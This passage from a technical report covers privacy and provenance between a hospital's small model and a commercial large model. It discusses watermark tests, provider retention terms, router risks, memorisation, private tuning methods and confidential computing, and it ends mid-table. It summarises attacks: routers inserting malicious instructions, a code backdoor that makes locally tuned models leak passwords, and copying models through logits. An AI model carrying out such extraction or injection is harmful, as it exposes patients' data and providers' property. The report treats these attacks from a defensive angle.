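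### Innocent matches and missed copies

A watermark test could correctly show that a company's model was trained on a provider's outputs even if the company had never used the provider's API. The web contains a lot of AI-generated text, such as the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data, and workers paid to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot. A company can also download a public dataset without knowing which model wrote it. The amount of watermarked text can help distinguish the possible sources, since stray web pages are unlikely to make up a tenth of a carefully chosen fine-tuning set.

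Models can also resemble each other because they started from the same open model or learned from the same data. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether one model descended from another by comparing their answers to 3,000 prompts. The test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships, but 5 to 10 per cent of the relationships it reported were false. With more prompts, it found more true relationships, but a larger share of the relationships it reported were false because it began to pick up models that were merely similar.

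Copying is even harder to trace when it may have passed through several models. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, found signs that DeepSeek's R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. R1 also shared o1's unusual use of special characters. But the same method ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open model. OpenAI might have trained GPT-OSS on their answers, or all these models might share some of o1's traits. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, and they call all these findings preliminary.

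A copier can weaken the evidence by having a second model paraphrase the answers before training on them. This replaces many of the word choices that carry a green-list watermark. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether a test of style would then point to the original model, the paraphraser, both or neither. Using several teachers also makes each one harder to identify, and *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) could only partly separate their contributions. A fingerprint based on meaning should survive paraphrasing better than one based on words, but a copier that knows the pattern could remove it.

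An owner that runs many tests is also more likely to find a false match by chance. If a test wrongly flags one innocent model in 1,000, using it on 100 innocent models gives an almost 10 per cent chance of at least one false match. The owner should therefore choose the key, the questions and the threshold before looking at the suspect's answers, report every model it tested, and let an independent examiner repeat the test.

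The owner's case is strongest when a watermark match agrees with its own sales records. For example, the owner could use a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. A match with that key would indicate that the other model had learned from answers sold to those accounts, and would make it much less likely that the model had picked up watermarked text from the web. The owner would still have to show who was behind the accounts, and that nobody had resold or published the answers.

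## What does the owner of the small model stand to lose?

A client that calls a large model gives the provider private data, specialist knowledge and some control over the client's own product. Contracts limit what the provider may do with these, but the client can seldom check whether the provider complies. For example, a hospital might use its own small model to read and draft letters, and call a commercial large model for hard cases. The hospital can withhold some information, but the large model may then give worse answers.

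### What an ordinary request gives away

The hospital's software may search its internal files and add what it finds to the prompt, a technique called *retrieval*. For a patient who reacts badly to a drug, the prompt could include her history, the hospital's dosing protocol and its specialists' notes on similar cases. Her history is private, and the protocol and notes are trade knowledge that a competitor, or a provider building a medical product, might want.

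Sending only hard cases exposes fewer patients, but those patients may be easier to identify, because a rare disease narrows down who the patient could be far more than a broken wrist does.

Requests also accumulate in the provider's logs. If the hospital sends 200 cases a day and the provider keeps each one for 30 days, the provider holds 6,000 cases at any time. An intruder or a dishonest employee might read them.

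### What three providers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they do not train on business clients' API data without permission. They differ more in what they store. The table compares their terms in late 2026, based on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's developer documentation, and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and its page on abuse monitoring.

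| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Deleted within 30 days | In monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Cached for up to 24 hours by default |
| Requests flagged as possible abuse | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 90 days, for clients on standard terms |
| Most capable models | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos, with some exceptions | OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models | Up to 30 days for other companies' models classed as "Advanced AI" |
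| Zero retention | By arrangement | With OpenAI's approval | Client must change several settings |

The first entry for Anthropic comes from its help page, but its API documentation says that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The hospital should plan for the longer retention period unless its contract says otherwise.

"Zero retention" also has exceptions. Even under such an arrangement, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Questions about poisons or dangerous infections might trigger a safety classifier, and if 1 per cent of the hospital's 200 daily requests did so, Anthropic could eventually hold about 1,460 of them. OpenAI's zero retention does not cover uploaded files or *vector stores*, which are searchable indexes of a client's documents. If a hospital uploads its protocols for retrieval, OpenAI keeps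 them until the hospital deletes them.

An American hospital also needs an agreement that satisfies HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic's version relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. Hospitals with this agreement can use Anthropic's most capable models through its HIPAA-ready API, with 30-day retention. The API rejects most requests that use features outside the agreement, but it cannot prevent every mistake. For example, a patient's name in a *schema*, the template that sets the format of an answer, does not get the same protection as one in the message.

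### Resellers and cloud platforms

The hospital might buy access through a router or reseller because it is cheaper or offers several models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. Between the two connections, the router holds the prompt, the attached documents, the answer and any passwords in plain text and can change them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which 9 inserted malicious instructions for the client's software and 18 misused passwords or keys sent through them.

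Resellers can also supply something other than what they advertise. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, compared 20 of them with the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheap resellers, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's. With so few resellers, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API, and at least one charged for the extra tokens.

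Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in the 3,332 responses they screened. But they could not test whether resellers store conversations, because a reseller can save everything and still return correct answers. Anthropic has accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations, which suggests that stored conversations have buyers.

Xie and colleagues built a router that handles unencrypted text only inside a trusted execution environment. The client checks which software is running there before sending anything. The router adds about 6 milliseconds per request. The design protects the hospital from the router's operator, but the provider still sees the whole request.

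A large cloud platform is a safer intermediary, though the hospital still needs to know who receives its logs. For some models, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires clients to let it keep their data and share it with the model's provider. Google sets the same condition for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's API documentation, however, retained data stays within the cloud company's environment. A hospital should ask both companies for a written explanation of the difference.

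### When the provider hosts the tuned model

If the hospital has the provider tune a large model on its letters, the provider holds both the letters and the adapter trained on them. OpenAI keeps tuning jobs until the client deletes them, and zero retention does not cover these jobs. If the hospital changes provider, the adapter will probably be useless to it.

The tuned model can also repeat text from its training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 blank email headers. Its replies contained on average 374 different addresses from emails in its training data. Those emails were part of the model's original training, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning made personal details easier to extract.

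*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) examined what medical models reproduced when prompted with details of a hospital visit. In the sections of the notes with the most memorised text, 36 per cent of the memorised tokens came from standard templates, so not all reproduced text harms a patient. Of the passages that revealed clinical facts about a patient, 37.5 per cent appeared in several of that patient's notes. The paper concludes that copying old notes into new ones probably makes memorisation worse. The 37.5 per cent figure alone cannot prove this, because repeated passages may be just as common in the records as a whole. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the number of times a personal detail appeared in the training data did not reliably predict whether a small Llama model leaked it. Removing duplicates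 is therefore sensible, but it may leave many details exposed.

Someone who already has a patient's record might be able to tell whether the hospital used it for tuning by comparing how well the tuned and original models predict it. Suppose tuning reduces the loss on this record by 0.7 nats per token, but by only 0.3 on similar records from elsewhere. The larger drop suggests that the record was in the training data, which could reveal that the person was a patient at, say, an addiction clinic. One such attack on LoRA adapters achieved an *AUC* of about 0.77, meaning that, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would rank the training record as likelier 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The attack therefore leaks some information about whose records were used, but its result for any one patient is far from certain.

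The risk is greatest if the hospital puts the tuned model in a public chatbot, where anyone can question it. Tuning its own small model would keep the letters and the adapter in the hospital, and joint tuning methods aim for a compromise. Any tuned model could still repeat records to its users.

### Removing details before sending

The small model can also filter what the large model receives. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which the small model removes personal details, rewrites the prompt or selects only the facts the large model needs. One such system uses models like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to anonymise real clinical letters.

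Suppose a letter says that Maria Novak, 61, a teacher in a named village, has had numb feet since chemotherapy in March. The small model could send the large model "a 61-year-old patient with numb feet that began during chemotherapy two months ago", then add the name back to the answer it receives. Replacing the date with an interval hides the treatment date but preserves the medically useful fact of how long ago the numbness began.

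The filter may miss a name, and the remaining text may still identify the patient. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites attacks that used the surrounding text to reconstruct removed details with high accuracy. Removing too much can make the answer worse, since a patient's job may be irrelevant to diagnosing numb feet but essential to explaining a welder's cough. Redaction also does little to protect the hospital's trade knowledge, because a dosing protocol reveals the hospital's methods even without patient names.

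### Asking only for a plan

The hospital could instead send a general question and add the private details itself. In *CoGenesis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a large model write an outline from a general request, and a small model complete the outline using the user's private information. They tested this on three kinds of writing, with GPT-4-turbo as both the large model and the judge. The small model in the table has 1.6 billion parameters.

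| Who writes the text | What the provider sees | Personal writing tasks | Emails | Abstracts of academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, with private details | Everything | 8.85 | 8.31 | 8.64 |
| Large model, without them | General request | 6.10 | 5.10 | 8.42 |
| Small model, before tuning | Nothing | 6.88 | 6.03 | 7.32 |
| Small model, after tuning | Nothing | 8.30 | 7.58 | 7.96 |
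| Tuned small model, with the large model's outline | General request | 8.48 | 7.68 | 8.28 |

Keeping the private details from the large model lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.63 points compared with sending everything. But on the personal writing tasks, tuning raised the small model's score by 1.42 points, and the outline added only 0.18. On the abstracts, where private details mattered least, the large model did better alone than with the small model.

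These scores may overstate how well the small model does on the personal writing tasks, since GPT-4 wrote the examples used to tune it. Human judges also compared texts from a different pair, Qwen models with 72 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. The version with an outline won 27 of 50 comparisons against the tuned small model working alone and lost 20, a margin that chance could easily produce.

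CoGenesis also has a version that combines the two models' probabilities for each token:

*p* = *w* × *p*(small) + (1 − *w*) × *p*(large)

A third, very small model chooses the weight *w* given to the small model's prediction. Suppose a patient takes warfarin. The hospital's model, which has the patient's record, gives the word "warfarin" a probability of 0.8, while the large model, which doesn't have the record, gives it 0.1. If *w* is 0.9, the combined probability is 0.73. This method raised the small Qwen model's score from 7.44 to 8.12, but it leaks more information to the large model's provider. The large model needs the reply so far to predict the next word, so the provider learns about the warfarin as soon as the word is written.

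Zhang and colleagues reduced this leak by using the large model only at the start of each reply. Using it for the first 32 tokens raised the score to 7.94 and achieved nearly three-quarters of the full gain, although most replies were over 500 tokens long. But in a hospital letter, the first 32 tokens might well include the patient's name. Since most commercial APIs don't provide the probabilities this method needs, the hospital would usually have to use the outline instead.

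Outlines seem best suited to routine letters, where the large model can suggest a structure without information about the patient. They are less promising for a difficult diagnosis, because the hospital would be withholding the details that make the case hard. Even a general question reveals the kind of case to the provider.

### Depending on the provider

A provider can change its terms after the hospital has built its systems around a model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company made Fable 5 subject to 30-day retention on 9 June 2026. A hospital with a zero-retention agreement could keep using the older models, but had to accept that retention to use Fable 5.

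Customers and competitors can push providers to retain less client data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a system in August for detecting misuse without keeping clients' data. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic as backing away from its retention rule weeks later, after businesses objected. That headline overstates the change, since Anthropic still listed 30 days as the default for these models in November. It was offering some clients zero retention for a limited time while it introduced a new system, and it reserved the right to withdraw the offer.

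The owner of the small model can also lose access to the large one. Google may suspend a client that does not resolve a suspected violation, and OpenAI shut down its video API in September 2026. Blocked requests can also disrupt a service, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. The hospital therefore needs a procedure for hard cases that works without the large model.

The hospital could depend less on the large model by training its small model on the large model's answers to the cases the small one found hard. But the provider's terms may forbid this, whether or not a court would enforce them. The hospital could avoid the problem by training on letters its doctors write themselves, but the terms may also apply if the doctors start from the large model's drafts. Such terms could also have affected the small model in CoGenesis, which improved on personal writing tasks after training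 on examples written by GPT-4.

### What the hospital can negotiate and check

The hospital can ask for zero retention, notice before a model is changed or retired, and deletion of its tuning data and adapter when the contract ends. It can also ask for permission to train its own model on the answers for internal use. A negotiated contract can improve significantly on the standard terms. Google, for instance, exempts clients with a master agreement from its ordinary logging of flagged prompts. OpenAI's new safety system uses storage that the client controls, and Anthropic plans to offer a similar option.

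The hospital can easily check some of this. It can inspect its retention settings, turn off Google's caching and compare a reseller's token counts with those from the official API. It can also run the same invented cases every week to see whether the model's answers have changed.

It is much harder to check whether the provider has deleted a log or kept its promise not to train on the data. The hospital could include a distinctive fictional patient in its requests and later test whether a new model can reproduce the details. If the model can, that is strong evidence of a leak or of training, but if it can't, the provider might still have used the data. It is safer not to send information that would do serious harm if it leaked.

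## Can the models be tuned together without sharing weights or data?

Yes, researchers have tuned large models on a client's private data without sending the data to the provider or the whole model to the client. But the two sides exchange substitutes, such as a compressed model, a few tuned layers or a set of logits, and each substitute reveals part of what it replaces. Most claims that these methods protect privacy are based on experiments, few of which included an attacker.

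Suppose a hospital wants a commercial large model to write letters the way its doctors do. Ordinary tuning needs the doctors' letters and the model's weights in one place, but the hospital won't send its letters to the provider and the provider won't send the weights to the hospital.

### Offsite-tuning

In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) proposed that the provider send the hospital a weaker version of its model to train with. The model's first two and last two layers form the adapter, which the hospital trains. Unlike LoRA, which adds new weights, the adapter consists of the model's own layers. The hospital can still apply LoRA within those layers to train fewer weights. The provider compresses the layers in between into an emulator, usually by leaving some out at regular intervals. For Meta's OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the researchers kept eight of the middle 20: the 1st,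 3rd, 6th, 9th, 11th, 14th, 17th and 20th.

The provider can then train the emulator to behave more like the full middle section. If *E* is the original middle section, *E*′ is the emulator and *x*ᵢ is what the lower adapter layers pass up for example *i*, the loss is

(1/*N*) Σ ‖*E*′(*x*ᵢ) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖²

The hospital receives 12 layers instead of 24. It trains the adapter on its letters, leaves the emulator unchanged and sends back only the adapter. The provider then puts the adapter's four tuned layers around its original 20. The method works as long as training with the emulator changes the adapter in roughly the same way as training with the full model would.

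Xiao and colleagues set two conditions for success. The large model with the tuned adapter must outperform the untuned large model, or the tuning has not helped. It must also outperform the tuned emulator, because otherwise the hospital could keep the emulator and stop paying. Ideally, it also performs nearly as well as a large model tuned in the ordinary way.

Later versions compress the model more carefully. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tries many combinations of layers and uses reinforcement learning to score how much each layer matters. It then replaces the least important layers with small trained networks and simplifies the attention weights in the rest. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't train the emulator. It looks for compression that makes the emulator itself worse while changing the adapter's training direction as little as possible.

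The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the same eight question-answering tests.

| Large model | Method | Untuned large model | Tuned emulator | Large model with tuned adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Offsite-tuning | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | ScaleOT | 42.5 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | GradOT | 42.5 | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | Offsite-tuning | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 |
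| OPT-6.7B | ScaleOT | 48.4 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | GradOT | 48.4 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | ScaleOT | 49.8 | 49.8 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | GradOT | 49.8 | 52.1 | 58.2 |

Every row meets both conditions, and ScaleOT matched ordinary tuning of OPT-1.3B, which also scored 49.9. But in six of the eight rows the tuned emulator beat the untuned large model. In those cases the hospital would own a model that did its particular job better than the provider's standard product, and would have to decide whether to pay for a few more points. On easy tasks there may be no extra points to gain. When Xiao and colleagues tuned an image model to recognise pet breeds, the emulator scored 96.2 per cent and the fully tuned model 95.8.

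All these models are very small by commercial standards. Xiao and colleagues noted that for a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, an emulator about a third the size of the middle section would still be huge. *EMLoC* (2025) uses emulators for a different purpose, to save memory when one party has both the model and the data.

### What the emulator and adapter reveal

An emulator made only by dropping layers exposes the original weights of the layers that remain. For OPT-6.7B, Xiao and colleagues kept 18 of the 28 middle layers and did no further training, so the client would receive 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. By comparison, the attacks through commercial APIs recovered no more than the last layer. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the emulator as a trade in which the provider gives up some of its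 model's privacy so that the client can keep its training data in-house.

ScaleOT and GradOT measure the provider's privacy by how much worse the tuned emulator performs than the plugged-in model. This gap shows what a client would lose by using the emulator as it is, but indicates little about what a client could achieve by training the emulator's own layers or using it as a starting point for distilling the large model. GradOT criticises earlier methods for lacking theory, but its own theory covers how well the adapter will fit the full model and does not limit what a client could reconstruct. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not ruled out reconstruction of the full model or of the client's data.

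One measurement suggests that a partial copy of a model can greatly help an attacker. *Gecko* (2026), a study of private inference, exposed all of a model except some neurons in its first two layers. The exposed part could not make accurate predictions by itself, but having it made a copying attack with 5,000 queries 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate. An emulator usually contains less of the model, so it would probably help an attacker less, but none of the offsite-tuning studies measured this.

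The hospital takes risks too. The provider has the adapter from before and after tuning, so it can try to tell whether the hospital used a particular patient's record. In offsite-tuning the provider always has the original model, and *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) warns that having it for reference makes such attacks much more successful.

The hospital also runs a model, and perhaps software, from the provider. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can rig the code shipped with a model so that the model memorises passwords and identity numbers during local tuning, then extract them by querying the tuned model. A dishonest provider in offsite-tuning would find this easier because the client returns the tuned layers. The hospital should at least read the code before running it.

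Offsite-tuning protects only the letters used for tuning. The finished model runs on the provider's servers, so the hospital has to send every new patient's letter there, even if the tuning itself leaks nothing.

### Proxy-tuning

The hospital can also leave the large model as it is and correct its predictions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small model, tune a copy of it, and measure how tuning changed its logits. They add that change to the large model's logits at every step:

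*z* = *z*(large) + *z*(tuned small) − *z*(untuned small)

Suppose a letter has reached "Take the tablets with", and the possible next words are "food", "water" and "milk".

| | food | water | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned small model | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Untuned small model | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

The correction lowers the large model's probability for "food" from 67 to 36 per cent and raises its probability for "water" from 24 to 59 per cent. Tuning did not change the small model's logits for "food" or "milk", so the correction leaves the large model's logits for those words unchanged. The user can also scale the correction. At half strength, the logits would be 2 for "food", 1.75 for "water" and 0 for "milk", so "food" would remain the most likely word.

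Liu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter one. On average over five measures, this closed 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned large model and Meta's own chat version. One measure of truthfulness inflates that average, because the steered model beat the chat version on it, which counts as closing more than the whole gap. On school arithmetic, steering closed only about half the gap. The next table gives scores in per cent for models tuned to a particular kind of work.

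| Task | Tuned 7B model alone | Untuned 70B | 70B with proxy-tuning | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| School arithmetic | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science programming | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning worked nearly as well as tuning the large model directly for trivia, where a large model's wider knowledge helps. But for programming, a client would have done about as well using only its own small model.

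The only commercial model in the study was GPT-3.5, whose API returned five log-probabilities per token. That was enough for multiple-choice questions about recent news because each answer is a single letter. Proxy-tuning raised accuracy slightly, from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, even though the tuned small model scored only 37.2 per cent by itself. The researchers had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those same questions.

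The basic method also requires the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for single bytes of text, and uses 1-billion-parameter OLMo models to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Wang and colleagues describe another fix, which converts the small model's output into ordinary text and re-encodes it for the large model. They also describe CPT, a method that includes the large model when tuning the small one, because a small model tuned alone may learn corrections that suit only itself.

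Proxy-tuning lets the hospital use its tuned model without sharing the weights or the training letters, but either the hospital or the provider has to combine the models' logits. If the hospital does it, the provider must send a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every step. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 16 million logits for a 500-token letter. These logits would expose the large model's last layer and help the hospital imitate the model. If the provider combines the logits, the hospital has to send its own, which the provider could use to imitate the hospital's model. In both cases, the provider sees the letter as it is generated.

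Liu and colleagues urged companies to share their models' output probabilities so that clients could use methods such as proxy-tuning. Most providers have since withheld them, so proxy-tuning is mainly limited to open models and to partners with a special agreement.

### Several small models and one large one

Ten hospitals together might have enough letters to improve a large model even if none has enough alone. In *FedMKT*, the clients and the provider exchange logits for a public set of examples. Each client tunes its small model on private data, runs it on the public examples, and sends the provider its logits and its loss on each one. For every example, the provider takes the logits from the client with the lowest loss, but only if that loss is lower than the large model's. If three clients had losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1, the large model would learn from the second client if its own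 loss were 0.8, but from none of them if it were 0.5. The provider then sends its own logits back, and the clients apply the same test.

The large model trains on a mixture of two losses:

*L* = λ*L*(correct answers) + (1 − λ)*L*(selected logits)

When the models divide words differently, the software matches the most similar pieces, so "util" in one vocabulary corresponds to "utilize" in another.

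The researchers tested LLaMA2-7B with four small models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The large model's score on common-sense questions rose from 39.5 to 71.8 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent when the researchers pooled everybody's data. The small models' gains varied more. One model's score rose from 52.2 to 62.2 per cent on a test of word meanings, while another gained 0.3 points on the common-sense questions.

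It is unclear how much of the large model's gain came from the clients. The large model also trained on the correct answers to the public examples, and no baseline measures the effect of that training alone. When all the clients used the same type of small model, the large model's common-sense score rose to 71.3 per cent with four clients and 71.0 per cent with one, so the public examples may account for much of the gain.

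This exchange gives clients the large model's logits by design, so it is a form of permitted distillation. It may also expose the last layer, because 41 public examples of 100 tokens each would provide more sets of logits than LLaMA2-7B's hidden size of 4,096. *FedMKT* cites experiments suggesting that clients reveal less by sharing logits on public data than by sharing weights or training updates, but it says that no theory guarantees this. *EFFEKT* (2026) also trains a provider's large model and its clients' small models to learn from each other.

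*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) returns to sending clients part of the large model, arguing that offsite-tuning loses too much accuracy because clients train only a few layers. The provider removes up to half of the large model's layers, choosing those that least change the data passing through them. Each client tunes the whole of this smaller model with LoRA. The provider then merges the clients' changes, giving less weight to clients whose changes conflict with the others', and replaces the corresponding layers of the large model with the updated ones.

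These are their results, in per cent, for LLaMA2-7B with half the layers removed and four clients. The language tests include judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Question answering | Language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Large model, federated offsite-tuning | 47.7 | 58.3 |
| Half-size model, untuned | 22.4 | 52.1 |
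| Half-size model, tuned | 42.6 | 86.0 |
| Large model with the tuned layers written in | 59.4 | 80.4 |
| Large model tuned on pooled data | 65.9 | 88.6 |

Offsite-tuning barely helped here, which suggests that ScaleOT's near-perfect results depend on the model, the tests and the compression. *FedProxy* did much better, but on the language tests it failed the condition that the large model should beat the half-size model the client holds. A client with that kind of work would have no reason to go back to the provider. The half-size model scored 86.0 per cent and the large one 80.4. With Mistral-7B as the large model, the scores were 85.6 and 84.4.

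Clients receive the half-size model in order to tune it, so its threat to the provider's property should be judged by its tuned scores. Fan and colleagues instead cite its low scores before tuning as evidence that the threat is small. The tuned scores do support that conclusion for question answering, where the half-size model was nearly 17 points behind. Fan and colleagues state that by protection they mean less direct exposure of the large model, without any formal guarantee.

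### Methods that come with proofs

In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), clients send only written answers to public prompts, and the server combines them into a set of agreed answers for training. The paper proves that if each client tunes its model with *differential privacy*, the shared answers are differentially private too.

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. With a privacy level of ε, adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance in some versions. At ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65. Anything computed from the tuned model, including its answers, has the same protection as long as the letters are not used again. Each new round of tuning on the same letters weakens the protection. Under the simplest rule the levels add up, so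 ten rounds at 0.5 give a total of 5 and a factor of about 148, which is a very weak guarantee. Answers from a model tuned without differential privacy have no such guarantee at all. The guarantee also covers only individual records and does not protect the hospital's general expertise, which the answers are meant to share.

A system can also leak even when its security proof is correct. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked three secure tuning systems in which the provider owns a secret LoRA adapter, the client owns the training data and the base model is public. The systems hide the client's data from the provider, but at each step they show the client some results computed with the adapter (hidden vectors in one system, logits in the other two). The client can train its own adapter until it produces the same results.

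On a test of sentiment in film reviews, after a single training step with 32 examples, a copy fitted to the hidden vectors agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2 per cent of test inputs, and a copy fitted to logits agreed on about 94 per cent. The logits figure is less alarming given that a client that ignored the provider and trained on its own examples reached up to 92.2 per cent agreement on the three easier tasks. To gain much from logits, the client also had to slip extra public sentences into its training batches. On the hardest task the attacks clearly worked, with 83 to 93 per cent agreement against at most 72 for the client's own model. The attacks do not contradict the systems' security proofs, which allowed the client to see the hidden vectors or logits.

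Xie and colleagues' own system, also called VeilTune, uses *secure multi-party computation*, in which the two sides calculate with numbers that neither can read. To hide the number 5, for example, the software might give one side 1,203 and the other −1,198. Each number looks random by itself, and only the sum reveals the 5. VeilTune does all training this way and reveals only the finished adapter, which goes to the provider. On four tasks, its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 points of that of ordinary training.

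The proof assumes that both sides follow the procedure and that an independent party supplies the random numbers. It doesn't cover what the finished adapter might still reveal about the training data. More important for the hospital's case, VeilTune hides an adapter for a public model, and the experiments used RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. Because the base weights are public, each side can multiply its shares by them without contacting the other, which reduces communication. A provider with a secret model of hundreds of billions of parameters would lose that advantage, which is one reason to consider protected hardware instead.

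## Can weights stay secret on a machine someone else controls?

Current hardware can hide weights from an ordinary administrator of the machine they run on, but it is much less reliable against an owner who is willing to open the case. If a hospital runs a commercial large model in its own data centre so that patients' letters never leave the building, the provider has to worry about the hospital and its staff. A hospital that rents a cloud server to run its own small model has to worry about the cloud company. A company that ships a small model inside a phone app gives the weights file to every customer.

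### Stolen files

A thief who copies an unencrypted weight file can use the model for the price of the computing power. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published the usual reference on preventing this, which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional attackers who aren't specifically targeting the company. Level 3 is meant for cybercrime groups and insiders, level 4 for routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 for those states' top-priority operations. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways to attack.

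Their size gives large models some protection. RAND notes that the leading models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. At 100 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to copy. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about 21 minutes, so the client's small model is much easier to steal.

When RAND wrote its report, it knew of one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into the developers' servers.

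In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), such know-how is harder to protect than weights, because some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

### How confidential computing works

Encrypting the weights file protects it on disk, but the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. *Confidential computing* keeps them hidden at that stage too, by running the model in a trusted execution environment. This is usually a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software cannot access. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the GPU itself, which does most of the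 model's computation.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the procedure. In the hospital's case it would go roughly like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital, but keeps the decryption key on a separate server.
2. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine from the provider's software. The processor computes a short fingerprint of that software, which would change if anyone had altered it.
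3. The virtual machine asks for the key and sends *attestation* evidence, which includes the fingerprint and signatures from the processor and GPU.
4. A verification service checks the signatures, with help from the chip makers, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the provider's server releases the key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering prompts.

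The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The check normally happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual answers.

The hospital also benefits because the provider does not see its prompts. But the provider wrote the software that handles them, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the design does not protect against a malicious software image from the provider. The hospital therefore has to control which network connections the virtual machine can make.

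The same procedure works when a client's model runs in a provider's cloud, as in Apple's arrangement with Google. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes that arrangement as combining Intel TDX, confidential NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's own security chip. If a cloud company also verified its own machines, clients would have to take its word for the result. For one of its confidential computing services, Google now lets Intel verify the machines instead.

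### The cost in speed

On recent GPUs, the slowdown from running confidentially can be very small, though it depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the older H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200, and NVIDIA tested its own B300. The table shows how much output per second each GPU lost.

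| GPU | Model | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
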